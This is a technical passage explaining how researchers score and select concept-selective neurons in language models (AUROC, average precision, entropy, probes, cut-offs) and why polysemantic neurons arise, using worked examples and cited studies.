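AUROC = (pairs in which the positive passage is higher + half the tied pairs) / all pairs

Four passages on each side make 16 pairs. Neuron A has a higher value on the technical passage in all 16, so it scores 1.0. Neuron B has a higher value on the technical passage only in the four pairs that include the passage with a value of 12. The other 12 pairs are ties, which count as half each, so it scores (4 + 6)/16 = 0.625. Neuron C has a lower value on the technical passage in all 16 pairs, so it scores 0.

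The order is therefore A, B, C, and C comes last despite having the largest difference of means. This one-sided ranking measures how reliably a high activation indicates technical text. The sign of a gated neuron's activation is arbitrary, so there is usually no reason to prefer high values. A two-sided version, which takes the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, gives 1.0 for both A and C.

AUROC uses only the order of the values, so one extreme passage can't dominate it and rescaling has no effect. But it ignores how far apart the values are. A neuron whose activation is 1.001 on every technical passage and 1.000 on every other passage still scores 1.0. With small sets, many neurons tie at the top, and the researcher needs another score to choose among them.

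A neuron can also indicate a concept with values in the middle of its range. Suppose its activation is 1 on technical passages, 0 on half of the other passages and 2 on the rest. The activation identifies every technical passage, but the AUROC is 0.5 and the difference of means is zero.

### Average precision and expert units

Average precision measures how free the top of a ranking is from negative examples. The researcher sorts the passages from highest to lowest activation and goes down the list. At each positive passage, they calculate the precision, which is the share of passages so far that are positive. The score is the mean of these values:

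average precision = (sum of the precision at each positive passage) / (number of positive passages)

Tied passages enter the list together. For neuron B, the precision is 1 at the first passage and 4/8 for the three technical passages tied at zero, so the score is (1 + 3 × 0.5)/4 = 0.625. For neuron C, the technical passages all rank last, with precision values of 1/5, 2/6, 3/7 and 4/8. Their mean is 0.37, the lowest possible score with four passages on each side. Unlike AUROC, average precision doesn't fall to zero for a perfectly reversed neuron, so subtracting it from 1 doesn't give the score for the opposite direction. Getting that score requires reversing the sign of the activations and recalculating.

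The share of positives affects the score because negatives compete for the same places in the list. Suppose a neuron puts two technical passages first, then one non-technical passage, then two more technical ones and finally three non-technical ones. The average precision is

(1 + 1 + 3/4 + 4/5) / 4 = 0.89

Now replace each non-technical passage with ten that have the same activation. Ten negatives instead of one come between the second and third technical passages, and the score falls to

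(1 + 1 + 3/13 + 4/14) / 4 = 0.63

The neuron behaves as before, and its AUROC is still 0.875. This sensitivity is useful if the contrast sets have the same proportions as the text of interest, because the score then reflects how many false alarms to expect. But it makes scores hard to compare between sets with different proportions. A neuron that ranks passages at random has an average precision roughly equal to the share of positives, so a chance score is about 0.5 with equal sets and 0.02 if 2% of passages are technical.

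Suau and colleagues developed a method to steer text generation using what they call expert units. They treat each unit as a separate classifier, score it by average precision, and keep those that score above a cut-off. In *ExpertLens*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) examined whether such units reveal how a model organises concepts.

In their main test, Fedzechkina and colleagues compared the overlap between two words' sets of expert units with people's ratings of how similar the words are, for pairs such as "cat" and "dog". In the first version of the study, which used 1,000 word pairs, the rank correlations were 0.70, 0.77 and 0.79 for Pythia models with 70 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters, while agreement between people was 0.84. Vectors for the single words, taken from the models' final layers, reached at most 0.25. This comparison favours the expert units, because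 they come from hundreds of sentences about each concept, while each vector comes from a word without context. The final version added whole-sentence vectors and dictionary features to the comparison, and the expert units matched human ratings better than either.

Fedzechkina and colleagues also found that larger models had more experts, even as a proportion of their units. In the 12-billion-parameter model, MLP layers had more experts than attention layers, and deeper MLP layers generally had more than earlier ones. But with a strict cut-off of 0.9, more of the experts were in earlier layers.

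The match with human ratings was best at the loosest cut-off, 0.5. Experts for related concepts also overlapped heavily. Across ten domains, 32% to 76% of the experts that related concepts shared were also experts for the broader concept (42% for "animal"). The results therefore support the idea that the pattern across many moderately selective units carries meaning, but they are weaker evidence for neurons that each belong to one concept.

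The cut-off of 0.5 can exclude units whose activation tends to be higher when the concept is present. Fedzechkina and colleagues describe it as the line between a positive and a negative association with the concept, but they used 400 positive and 1,000 negative sentences, so the chance score was about 0.29. A unit with a score of 0.4 would fail the cut-off despite scoring above chance. The researchers also chose not to activate the experts, partly because the result depends on how many one selects, so the study doesn't test whether the models use them.

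### Activation-probability entropy

The scores so far compare two sets. With many classes, such as languages, a researcher could compare each class with all the others, but a single number that shows whether a neuron favours a few classes is often more convenient. Tang and colleagues proposed such a score, language activation probability entropy (LAPE), in 2024.

LAPE first finds the share of tokens in each language k on which the neuron's activation is positive, rₖ. It then divides these rates by their sum so that they add up to 1, and calculates the entropy of the result:

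pₖ = rₖ / (r₁ + r₂ + … )

LAPE = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … )

The entropy is zero if the neuron is positive in only one language and highest if the rates are all equal. With seven languages, the maximum is ln 7, or 1.95. A neuron that is positive on 60% of French tokens and 2% of tokens in each of the other six languages has an entropy of 0.75.

Dividing by the sum removes the neuron's overall level of activity from the score. A neuron that is positive on 0.6% of French tokens and 0.02% of the others also has an entropy of 0.75, although it hardly ever responds to French. A revised score by Zhang and colleagues therefore subtracts a multiple of the neuron's highest rate, which favours neurons that are often active in at least one language.

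Counting only the sign of each activation gives misleading scores in the worked example. If we treat technical and non-technical as two classes and use passages instead of tokens, neuron A is positive on every passage in both classes. Its entropy is therefore 0.69, the maximum for two classes, so it looks unselective even though its values for the two classes never overlap. Neuron B gets a perfect score of 0 because it is positive on only one passage, which is technical.

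Neuron C also scores 0, which makes it look like a neuron for non-technical writing, because it is never positive on technical text and has a value of 0.1 on one ordinary passage. If that value had been zero, both rates would be zero and the score would be undefined. A search based on positive activations therefore misses the neuron that responds most consistently to technical text in the example.

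### Comparing whole distributions

In September 2026, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* proposed a method that uses the full range of values. For each neuron and language, it builds a histogram of the activations, based on 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text per language. It then measures how much each pair of histograms has in common:

overlap = ∫ min(p(v), q(v)) dv

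Here p and q are the densities of activation v in the two languages. The overlap is the area under whichever curve is lower at each value of v. It is 1 if the curves are identical and 0 if the two languages share no activation values. In the worked example, it is 0 for neurons A and C. It is 0.75 for neuron B, which has the same value on three quarters of the technical passages as on all the non-technical ones. The neuron that marks technical text with middle values also has an overlap of 0.

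Next, the method divides the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other is as small as possible. If this largest overlap is below a cut-off, the method keeps the neuron and assigns it to the smaller group. A group can be a single language, such as French, or several, such as Chinese and Japanese.

Like AUROC, the overlap doesn't reflect how far apart values are once they are separate. It also needs a lot of data. With only four passages per set and narrow histogram bars, almost any two sets of values would fall into different bars, so nearly every neuron would look selective.

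To compare the neurons they chose with LAPE's in Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers replaced the activations of one language's neurons with their mean over the other six languages. They measured damage as the rise in negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the model gives the actual text a lower probability. Averaged over seven languages on Wikipedia text, the damage per neuron to the target language was 4.9 times as large as with LAPE. The other languages were almost unaffected. On a reading test, accuracy in the target language fell by 4.9 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for LAPE's neurons.

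The damage depended on which neurons the researchers moved, not just on how far they moved them. Moving the selected neurons raised the negative log-likelihood by 1.198, while moving random neurons from the same layers by the same number of standard deviations raised it by 0.013. The neurons that both methods chose were the most selective, and moving them damaged the target language about 200 times as much as the other languages. The ratio was 75 for neurons that only the new method chose and 5 for those that only LAPE chose.

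However, the intervention suits the new method because it undoes exactly the difference that the method uses to select neurons. When the researchers set the neurons to zero instead, the average damage on Wikipedia text was 0.37 for the new method and 0.41 for LAPE. The new method still did more damage per neuron, since it had selected 2,972 neurons to LAPE's 4,587, but its advantage was much smaller.

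Chinese was an exception under both interventions. The method found only 27 neurons for Chinese alone, and changing them had almost no effect. It assigned most Chinese neurons to a group shared with Japanese, and changing 232 of those damaged both languages. A one-against-the-rest contrast could easily miss such neurons or label them with only one of the languages. For technical writing, the equivalent might be a neuron that responds to both manuals and legal contracts.

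English shows the largest gap between the methods. Replacing the activations of LAPE's 61 English neurons with their means on other languages raised the negative log-likelihood of English text by 0.004, while doing the same to the new method's 188 neurons raised it by 1.47. About 70% of those 188 neurons had a negative average activation on English, which *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* presents as evidence that negative values carry information about language.

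The study's main experiments use only the gate factor σ(gate·x) as the activation, which can't fall below about −0.28. The 188 neurons averaged 0.05 on English and 0.69 on the other languages, so most of them may simply be neurons that are active on other languages and nearly inactive on English. This would explain why setting them to zero did almost no damage to English text, since they were already close to zero there. It also fits a generation test in which changing the negative neurons switched the output from English to another language 75% of the time on average, compared with 1% for LAPE's neurons.

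If this is right, the sign only partly explains why LAPE missed these neurons. LAPE selects neurons with low entropy, which are active in only a few languages. A neuron that is equally active in six languages and never in English has an entropy of ln 6, or 1.79, close to the maximum of 1.95. A two-sided AUROC for English against the rest would probably have found many of these neurons.

Counting positive values is even less useful for a neuron's full activation, which also includes the factor up·x. In both models that the study examined closely, the gate factor was positive on 25% to 29% of tokens, and the rate differed between languages. Because up·x can have either sign, the full activation was positive on almost exactly half of the tokens in every layer, which left little variation for the entropy to measure.

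When the researchers selected neurons in Llama by the full activation but still changed the gate factor, the ratio of target damage to other damage fell from 22.8 to 4.5 for LAPE and from 273.7 to 193.9 for the new method. Values like neuron C's −3 can occur only in the full activation, so a search that records only the gate factor can't distinguish −3 from +3.

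## Choosing a group of neurons with a trained classifier

The scores so far rate neurons one at a time, so they can miss a concept that shows only in a combination of neurons. Take two more invented neurons and their activations on four technical and four non-technical passages:

| | Technical passages | Non-technical passages |
|---|---|---|
| D | 2, 5, 8, 11 | 2, 5, 8, 11 |
| E | 1, 4, 7, 10 | 3, 6, 9, 12 |
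| D − E | 1, 1, 1, 1 | −1, −1, −1, −1 |

Neuron D has the same values in both sets, so its AUROC is 0.5. Neuron E tends to be slightly lower on technical text, with a two-sided AUROC of 0.625. But the difference between the two neurons' values separates the sets perfectly.

This can happen if both neurons respond to something unrelated to the concept. Suppose D's activation depends only on how much punctuation a passage has, and E's activation is the same amount, minus 1 on technical text and plus 1 on other text. Subtracting E from D cancels the effect of punctuation, leaving 1 for technical text and -1 for other text. D alone contains no information about whether a passage is technical, but a classifier needs it to remove the effect of punctuation from E. A neuron can therefore belong to a useful group without being selective for the concept.

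### Linear probes and their penalties

A linear probe can find such combinations because it gives every neuron a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the activations, w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights, and b is a constant. The probe converts the score into the probability that the passage is technical, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). In the example, weights of 1 for D and −1 for E are enough.

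One layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, so with a few hundred passages, many different sets of weights fit the training labels perfectly. A penalty on large weights decides among them. Training minimises

loss = −Σ log P(correct label) + λ₁ Σ |wᵢ| + λ₂ Σ wᵢ²

The term with λ₁ is the L1 penalty (lasso), and the term with λ₂ is the L2 penalty (ridge). A probe with both is called an elastic net.

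L1 and L2 penalties distribute weight differently across neurons that behave alike. Suppose two neurons have identical activations and the probe needs a total weight of 2. Putting all the weight on one neuron gives a penalty of 2 under L1 and 4 under L2, while splitting it equally gives a penalty of 2 under both. L2 therefore spreads weight across similar neurons. The L1 penalty is the same either way, and if one neuron is slightly noisier, its weight usually falls to zero even though it is almost as selective as the other.

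Researchers then rank the neurons by the absolute size of their weights. They should first put the activations on a common scale, because a neuron with values ten times larger needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect on the classifier's output.

In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues used elastic-net probes on recurrent networks trained for translation and language modelling. In one translation network, a probe on all 2,000 or so units identified the part of speech of English words with 93.5% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 69.8% when the researchers zeroed the probe's inputs from all but the top 10% of units, and to 15.8% when they kept only the bottom 10%.

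Retraining the probe on each group gave 89.1% for the top units and 80.6% for the bottom ones. Much of the earlier gap therefore arose because the probe had learned its weights with all the units present. The results after retraining suggest that information about parts of speech is widespread, but choosing each word's most common tag gives 91.6%, so a probe could do well on the bottom units just by recognising words.

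Dalvi and colleagues compared properties by counting the units that made up the top 25% of a probe's total weight. The count was a couple of units for months of the year and several dozen each for nouns, verbs and adjectives. A stronger L1 penalty would have reduced these counts, so the differences between properties are more informative than the counts themselves.

### Allowing at most k neurons

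A k-sparse probe limits the number of neurons directly by allowing at most k non-zero weights. With k = 1, it finds the best single neuron. For larger k, the number of possible groups makes the search difficult. A layer of 14,336 neurons has about 103 million pairs and 5 × 10¹⁸ groups of five.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways to choose a group of k neurons. The fastest takes the k neurons whose mean activations differ most between the two example sets and trains a probe on them. Adaptive thresholding starts with a probe on many neurons, then repeatedly retrains it on fewer, keeping those with the largest weights. Optimal sparse probing uses an algorithm that can find a provably best group, but it is practical only for small k.

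To save time, Gurnee and colleagues first shortlisted neurons by difference of means, even for the last two methods. The proof of optimality therefore applies only to the shortlist. In the example above, neuron D has a difference of zero, so it would probably be left off the shortlist.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) still uses the fast method, applying it to 113 classification tasks with either neurons or learned features as inputs. It splits each gated neuron into a positive and a negative part before ranking, so that the two parts can be ranked separately.

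### Reading accuracy as a function of k

Researchers often plot a probe's accuracy on new passages against k, the number of neurons it uses. The concept looks concentrated if one neuron gives 95% and a hundred give 96%, and spread out if accuracy starts at 60% and climbs slowly, but either interpretation can be wrong.

If accuracy climbs slowly as neurons are added, the concept may have several parts. Suppose that a third of the technical passages are about programming, a third about medicine and a third about engineering, and that each subject has its own neuron that detects it perfectly. With equal numbers of technical and non-technical passages, the best single neuron gives 67% accuracy, two give 83%, and three give 100%. Neurons that each respond to many unrelated things could produce the same curve. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher can check which neurons are active on the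 same passage. If only one of the three is active on each technical passage, the concept is probably a union of subjects.

This check doesn't work for a concept that requires several properties at once. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of living female football players. Separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing football would all be active, and a probe would need all three.

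A high score at k = 1 doesn't show that other neurons lack the information either, as the sentiment neuron illustrates. A sparse probe leaves out neurons that duplicate the information in those already chosen, because they add nothing to its accuracy. To find them, one can remove the chosen neurons and search again, repeating until the probe does no better than one trained on random neurons.

Random neurons are also the right comparison for large k. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to recognise parts of speech from hidden-state coordinates of BERT. With 30 random coordinates, average accuracy was 81%, compared with 91% to 95% for coordinates chosen by one of four ranking methods. With 100 random coordinates it was 92%, compared with 95% to 98%. An accuracy of 92% with a group of 100 is therefore little evidence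 that those coordinates are more informative about parts of speech than random ones.

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern with probes that tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. About ten neurons chosen with an L1 penalty worked well, but small random groups also worked to some extent. The advantage of the chosen neurons grew as the groups became smaller.

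A large probe can reach high accuracy by detecting something other than the labelled concept. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to false statements. Sparse probes did badly, but accuracy rose to 90% with about 1,024 neurons. The researchers suspect that the larger probe was detecting signs of an unexpected completion rather than falsehood.

### The 2023 study of Pythia

Gurnee and colleagues probed the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 properties. The properties included languages, programming languages, parts of speech, features of LaTeX documents and facts about people. Pythia's MLPs are ungated, so their activations can't become strongly negative, whereas those of gated neurons can.

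The study measured each probe by its F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged examples that have the property, and recall is the share of examples with the property that the probe flags. Low precision with high recall suggests that a neuron responds to something broader than the concept, or to several unrelated things. High precision with low recall suggests that it responds to something narrower, such as French nouns rather than French in general.

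One set of experiments covered 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors". The positive examples ended in the compound, and the negative examples ended in a two-word phrase that shared only one word with it. Many single neurons in early layers separated the positive examples from the negative ones almost perfectly. But on a much wider sample of text, the same neurons were active on many unrelated phrases.

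For "social security", Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that each responded to the phrase but also to other things. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the sample. This works if the three neurons share few triggers besides that phrase, since another phrase may then strongly activate one of them but not all three. They regard this as an example of superposition.

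In a check against random mixtures of neurons, the best single neurons identified compound words more accurately than the best mixtures did. The information is therefore spread over several neurons but still partly aligned with individual neurons.

In the middle layers, by contrast, the researchers found neurons that are active throughout a particular kind of text, which they call context neurons. Examples include neurons for French, for code in the programming language Go, and for US patent documents, which are perhaps the closest of these to technical writing. The probes used each neuron's mean activation over a passage, but the researchers then examined its activation on individual tokens. For example, many programming languages use the word "return", but the Go neuron was active on it only in Go code.

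They also set context neurons to zero and measured how much the model's prediction loss increased. Zeroing one neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 43 times as many neurons. The loss on other kinds of text barely changed. This is evidence that the models use these neurons, though each one contributes little in the largest model.

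These results are weaker evidence that each neuron has only one meaning. The French neuron also responded to French names in text written in other languages, and many of the code neurons did not activate on comments within code. A neuron for scientific paper titles had an F1 score above 0.95, but paper titles made up less than half of the tokens that activated it. The rest were section headings, which were too rare in the random negative examples to lower the score much.

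On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per concept, but this varied by concept. Some concepts gained a dedicated neuron only in larger models. For others, the best single neuron became less accurate, possibly because several narrower neurons had replaced it. For example, a larger model might have separate neurons for capital letters in abbreviations, program constants and angry messages. A concept that has its own neuron in one model therefore may not have one in a larger model.

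The study also found neurons that responded to a person's gender or occupation, or to whether the person was alive. Zeroing these neurons one at a time had little effect on the model's ability to classify people by these properties. The model may have computed the properties elsewhere, or other neurons may have compensated for the zeroed one.

### Good probes with poor rankings

Two years earlier, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) raised two objections to this way of choosing neurons in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. First, researchers usually judge a ranking by training a probe on its top k neurons, but the probe's accuracy depends on the quality of the probe as well as the ranking. Second, even if a probe can predict a property from some neurons, the model may not use those neurons for that property.

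The experiments used hidden-state coordinates of multilingual BERT, 768 in each layer. The properties were grammatical ones such as tense, number and gender in nine languages. With three layers, this gave 156 combinations of language, property and layer. Antverg and Belinkov compared three rankings:

- The linear ranking uses the weights of an elastic-net probe, much as Dalvi and colleagues did.
- The Gaussian ranking uses a probe that assumes the values for each label follow a normal distribution. It starts with the best coordinate and repeatedly adds whichever one helps most.
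- The Probeless ranking uses the difference of means and no probe. With more than two labels, it adds up the differences between all pairs of labels.

They also reversed each ranking and added a random one, then tested all seven with both a linear and a Gaussian probe. In almost half of the 156 combinations, the proper rankings did best, the random one came next, and the reversed ones did worst, as expected. In the others, one probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own supposedly best ranking. Comparing each probe only on its own ranking would have led to the wrong conclusion about which ranking was better.

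Part of the explanation is memorisation. The Gaussian probe was usually more accurate on small groups, but it was also better at learning arbitrary labels for words. Its ranking still had some merit, since even the linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own when k was small.

To address the second objection, the researchers changed coordinates inside the model in English, Spanish and French. To alter a verb's tense, for example, they moved the chosen coordinates from the present-tense average towards the past-tense average. They counted how often the output became the same word with the property changed, such as "made" instead of "makes". The table gives the results for layer 12, at the point where changing more coordinates brought little further improvement.

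| Property | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking | Probeless ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% with 60 coordinates | 41% with 120 | 46% with 30 |
| Spanish number | 23% with 150 | 16% with 140 | 40% with 80 |
| Spanish gender | 26% with 130 | 16% with 110 | 35% with 60 |

The Gaussian ranking, which had been the best for probes with few coordinates, was the worst here. Probeless usually changed more words as intended and needed fewer coordinates, although its probing results had been mediocre. This supports the objection that the information a probe can read can differ from the information the model uses.

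But the test favours Probeless. The test shifts each coordinate in proportion to the difference between two averages, and Probeless selects the coordinates where that difference is largest, so it moves the model's internal state further than another ranking does with the same number of coordinates. Probeless's advantage was also less clear in a second multilingual model, XLM-R, where the linear ranking did about as well.

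When the researchers zeroed coordinates in layer 2, no ranking was clearly better than the others, and they could typically zero about 400 of the 768 without changing the output. For Spanish gender in that layer, moving the 50 coordinates ranked highest by Probeless changed 37% of words as intended, whereas zeroing the same 50 changed none as intended and caused errors on only 1%.

### Comparing rankings without known answers

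Rankings of neurons are hard to check because no one has a list of the correct neurons for a concept. Fan and colleagues instead judged rankings by how well they agreed across methods, assuming that neurons which several methods select are more likely to matter. They applied six methods to BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R and compared the top 10, 30 and 50 hidden-state coordinates for each concept.

The first measure is the average overlap between one method's set and each of the others. Overlap is the number of coordinates in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The second measure combines the methods' rankings, giving more weight to coordinates near the top, and computes each method's overlap with the combined ranking. The scores for parts of speech in BERT were as follows:

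| Method | Basis of the ranking | Average overlap | Overlap with combined ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless | Difference of means | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Elastic net | Probe weights, L1 and L2 | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Lasso | Probe weights, L1 | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| Ridge | Probe weights, L2 | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| Intersection over union | Match between high activations and labelled words | 0.156 | 0.365 |
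| Gaussian | Stepwise selection | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random | None | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Probeless was the method closest to the combined ranking in eight of the nine combinations of model and layer. On BERT, it shared up to 66% of its top coordinates with the elastic net, and the elastic net shared up to 64% with lasso. Most other pairs overlapped much less, and ridge never shared more than 29% with another method.

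A simple difference of means and a trained probe can lead to many of the same coordinates, which is reassuring. But every method used the same activations and labels, so a confound in the examples would affect them all. Three of the methods are also variants of one probe, so they can raise one another's scores. None of the methods tests whether the model uses the coordinates.

Scoring by agreement also penalizes a method that finds neurons the others miss. A method that picked out neurons D and E from the example at the start of this section would get fewer votes than methods that score neurons separately. The low scores of ridge and the Gaussian method therefore don't show that their choices were wrong. Fan and colleagues suggest that ridge finds groups of correlated neurons, and they call for more work on the Gaussian method.

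### Where to stop in the ranking

Any ranking needs a cut-off, and each cut-off implies something about how widely the model spreads the concept.

| Rule | Neurons kept in Llama 3.1 8B | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 459 | A few hundred neurons carry most of the concept |
| Top 1% | 4,588 | The concept involves thousands of neurons |
| Top 30% | 137,626 | Almost a third of the model's neurons are relevant |
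| Score above a threshold | Varies | The same score means the same thing for every concept |

A fixed percentage always selects the same number of neurons, even if the labels are meaningless. This makes interventions on different concepts easier to compare, but it can't show that one concept involves more neurons than another. If the percentage applies to each layer rather than to the whole model, taking the top 1% selects 143 neurons in every layer, even in layers where none of them is selective.

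Choosing a large percentage of neurons also makes overlap between concepts look more meaningful than it is. Two randomly chosen groups would share an average of 0.5 neurons if each contained 0.1% of the neurons, 46 at 1%, and about 41,000 at 30%. At the 30% cut-off, the groups for technical and legal writing could therefore share tens of thousands of neurons by chance.

With a score threshold, the number of selected neurons can differ between concepts and can be zero. But the threshold has to suit the score and the data. For example, the chance level of average precision depends on the share of positive passages. Shuffling the labels helps to find a threshold.

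Another option is to choose the smallest k that brings a probe close to its best accuracy on a separate set of passages. This suits researchers who want a compact classifier, but it leaves out neurons that duplicate the chosen ones and that the model may also use. Ablating the groups from several cut-offs can show whether a conclusion about the model depends on the choice of k.

*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) chose hidden-state coordinates by stability. For each of six text generators, it kept the coordinates that the probe selected in at least 12 of 15 repetitions when distinguishing the generator's output from human writing. This left 45 to 62 of 9,216 coordinates per generator. Probes restricted to these coordinates were 86.5% to 97.2% accurate, compared with 90.5% to 98.8% for the main probes. The rule can discard useful coordinates if several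 are interchangeable and the probe selects a different one each time.

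## Why one neuron carries several features, and how to detect it

A neuron can place high in any of these rankings and still respond to things unrelated to the concept. This polysemanticity has several possible causes, and contrast sets are badly suited to detecting it.

### More features than neurons

The best-known cause is superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied it in 2022 with toy models, which are small networks that compress a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then try to recover the list. Shi, Li and colleagues explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) that each feature has a direction in the hidden layer. The layer holds the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value.

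Suppose a passage can be technical, French or about sport, and two neurons have to store all three features. Two neurons have room for only two directions at right angles, so the three directions have to overlap. A good compromise is to place them 120 degrees apart:

technical = (1, 0), French = (−0.5, 0.87), sport = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of the two neurons' values with that feature's direction and sets negative results to zero.

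| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Technical, French and sport as read back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Sport | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Technical and French | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers any single feature perfectly. When two features are present, it recovers the right two at half strength, and when all three are present, it recovers none. If each feature occurs in 5% of passages, independently of the others, only 5% of passages with any feature have more than one. If each occurs in half of all passages, 57% do. Superposition therefore works best for rare features.

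Both neurons in this example are polysemantic, but this is easy to miss with a contrast set. If the positive examples are French and the negative examples are English recipes, neuron 2 has a value of 0.87 on every positive example and 0 on every negative one. It looks perfectly specific to French, although it responds just as strongly to sport, with the opposite sign.

One neuron can store two features if it takes a value of 1 for the first and −1 for the second. Shi and colleagues show that a readout that sets negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly when the features are rare. A linear readout, which can only scale and shift the neuron's value, explains at most half of the variance of either feature.

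A large layer can represent many more features than it has neurons. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The hidden units in the toy model have no nonlinearity of their own, so they are closer to hidden-state coordinates than to MLP neurons. In an MLP, which has a privileged basis, some neurons may respond to a single feature and others to several.

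### Polysemantic neurons when there is enough room

A network can develop polysemantic neurons even when it has enough neurons for every feature. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues trace this to the random weights at the start of training. By chance, one neuron begins slightly better correlated with a feature than the others. If training favours sparse activations, it strengthens the largest weights and shrinks the rest until this neuron alone represents the feature. If two unrelated features are initially best correlated with the same neuron, that neuron can end up representing both.

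With n features and m neurons, any two features have a 1/m chance of starting with the same best neuron. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of collisions is

n(n − 1) / 2m

About half of these collisions last. If both features push the neuron in the same direction, they interfere with each other, and training removes the weaker one from the neuron. If they push it in opposite directions, setting negative outputs to zero removes the interference, so both can stay. This leaves roughly n²/4m polysemantic neurons. For 256 features, the formula gives 64 in a layer of 256 neurons and 4 even in a layer of 4,096. Experiments over this range of layer sizes matched the formula fairly well.

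The experiments made it easy for features to share a neuron, because every training input contained just one feature. If two features often occurred together, a neuron that represented both would cause errors, and training might separate them. The toy model also had an explicit penalty on large activations, which ordinary language-model training doesn't include. The formula shows that random initialisation can produce polysemantic neurons, but for these reasons it can't predict how many Llama or Qwen has.

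Rotation is another possible cause. Two features can have perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons, such as (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron then responds to both features, even though there are as many neurons as features and the features don't interfere. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* also lists noise during training as a possible cause, such as dropout, which randomly switches off units. Spreading each feature over several neurons makes a network less vulnerable to such noise, but each neuron then helps represent several features.

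### Does a change of basis make single neurons meaningless?

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, call it an unwarranted assumption that individual positions in a vector have meanings. They imagine a network that gives "noun", "singular" and "animal" one position each. A change of basis could spread each concept over all three positions without changing the network's output. They see the same problem in an image classifier, where one neuron responded to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

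This holds for hidden-state coordinates but not for MLP neurons, which have a privileged basis. Solinsky and Pakhomov accept that nonlinearities encourage a network to concentrate meaning in individual neurons, but point out that polysemantic neurons still exist.

The stronger claim also conflicts with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the best single neurons identified compound words better than random mixtures did. A privileged basis makes a neuron more likely to have a recognisable meaning, but each neuron still needs checking.

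### An argument that overlap is inevitable

*LANCET* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a proof that polysemantic neurons must exist. LANCET is a method for reducing false or unsupported statements in a model's output. The proof concerns two goals: factuality, which means agreeing with established facts, and faithfulness, which means staying consistent with the text in the prompt. Each goal has a gradient, a list of numbers measuring how sensitive the model's error on that goal is to each neuron's activation.

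The dot product of the gradients is the sum, over all neurons, of the product of each neuron's two sensitivities. If every neuron mattered for at most one of the goals, each of these products would be zero, and so would the sum. Wang and colleagues assume that the average dot product isn't zero in real models, because the two goals depend on each other. Under that assumption, at least one neuron must matter for both.

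This shows that some overlap exists if the assumption holds, but not how much. For example, three neurons could have sensitivities of (4, 0, 0.1) for factuality and (0, 3, 0.1) for faithfulness. The dot product is 0.01, so the proof applies, but the only shared neuron hardly matters for either goal. If two neurons instead have sensitivities of (1, 1) for factuality and (1, −1) for faithfulness, both matter for both goals, but the dot product is zero. The dot product therefore can't measure how much two sets of neurons overlap.

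The features that share a neuron can also be related. For example, a neuron that responds to a person's name could help the model recall facts about that person and follow a text about them. The overlap has to be measured, as in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), which found an overlap of more than 60% between the GPT-2 neurons selected for the two classes of a film-review dataset.

### Why contrast sets hide the problem

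A neuron can separate two sets of equal size well and still be active mostly on text without the concept, because the concept is rare in natural text. The share of technical passages among those that activate it is:

technical share = πa / (πa + (1 − π)b)

Here π is the share of all passages that are technical, a is the share of technical passages that activate the neuron, and b is the share of other passages that do. For a neuron that is active on 60% of technical and 5% of other passages, with 3% of natural text technical, the result is

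0.03 × 0.6 / (0.03 × 0.6 + 0.97 × 0.05) = 0.018 / 0.0665 = 0.27

In natural text, only 27% of the passages that activate the neuron are technical, compared with 92% in contrast sets of equal size. For that share to reach 90%, the neuron could activate on no more than about 0.2% of non-technical passages.

Small contrast sets can't establish such a low rate. Even if the neuron is inactive on all 200 negative examples, it could still activate on as much as 1.5% of other text (the usual 95% confidence limit). At that rate, only 55% of the passages that activate it would be technical. Ruling out a rate above 0.2% would take about 1,500 negative examples with no activations.

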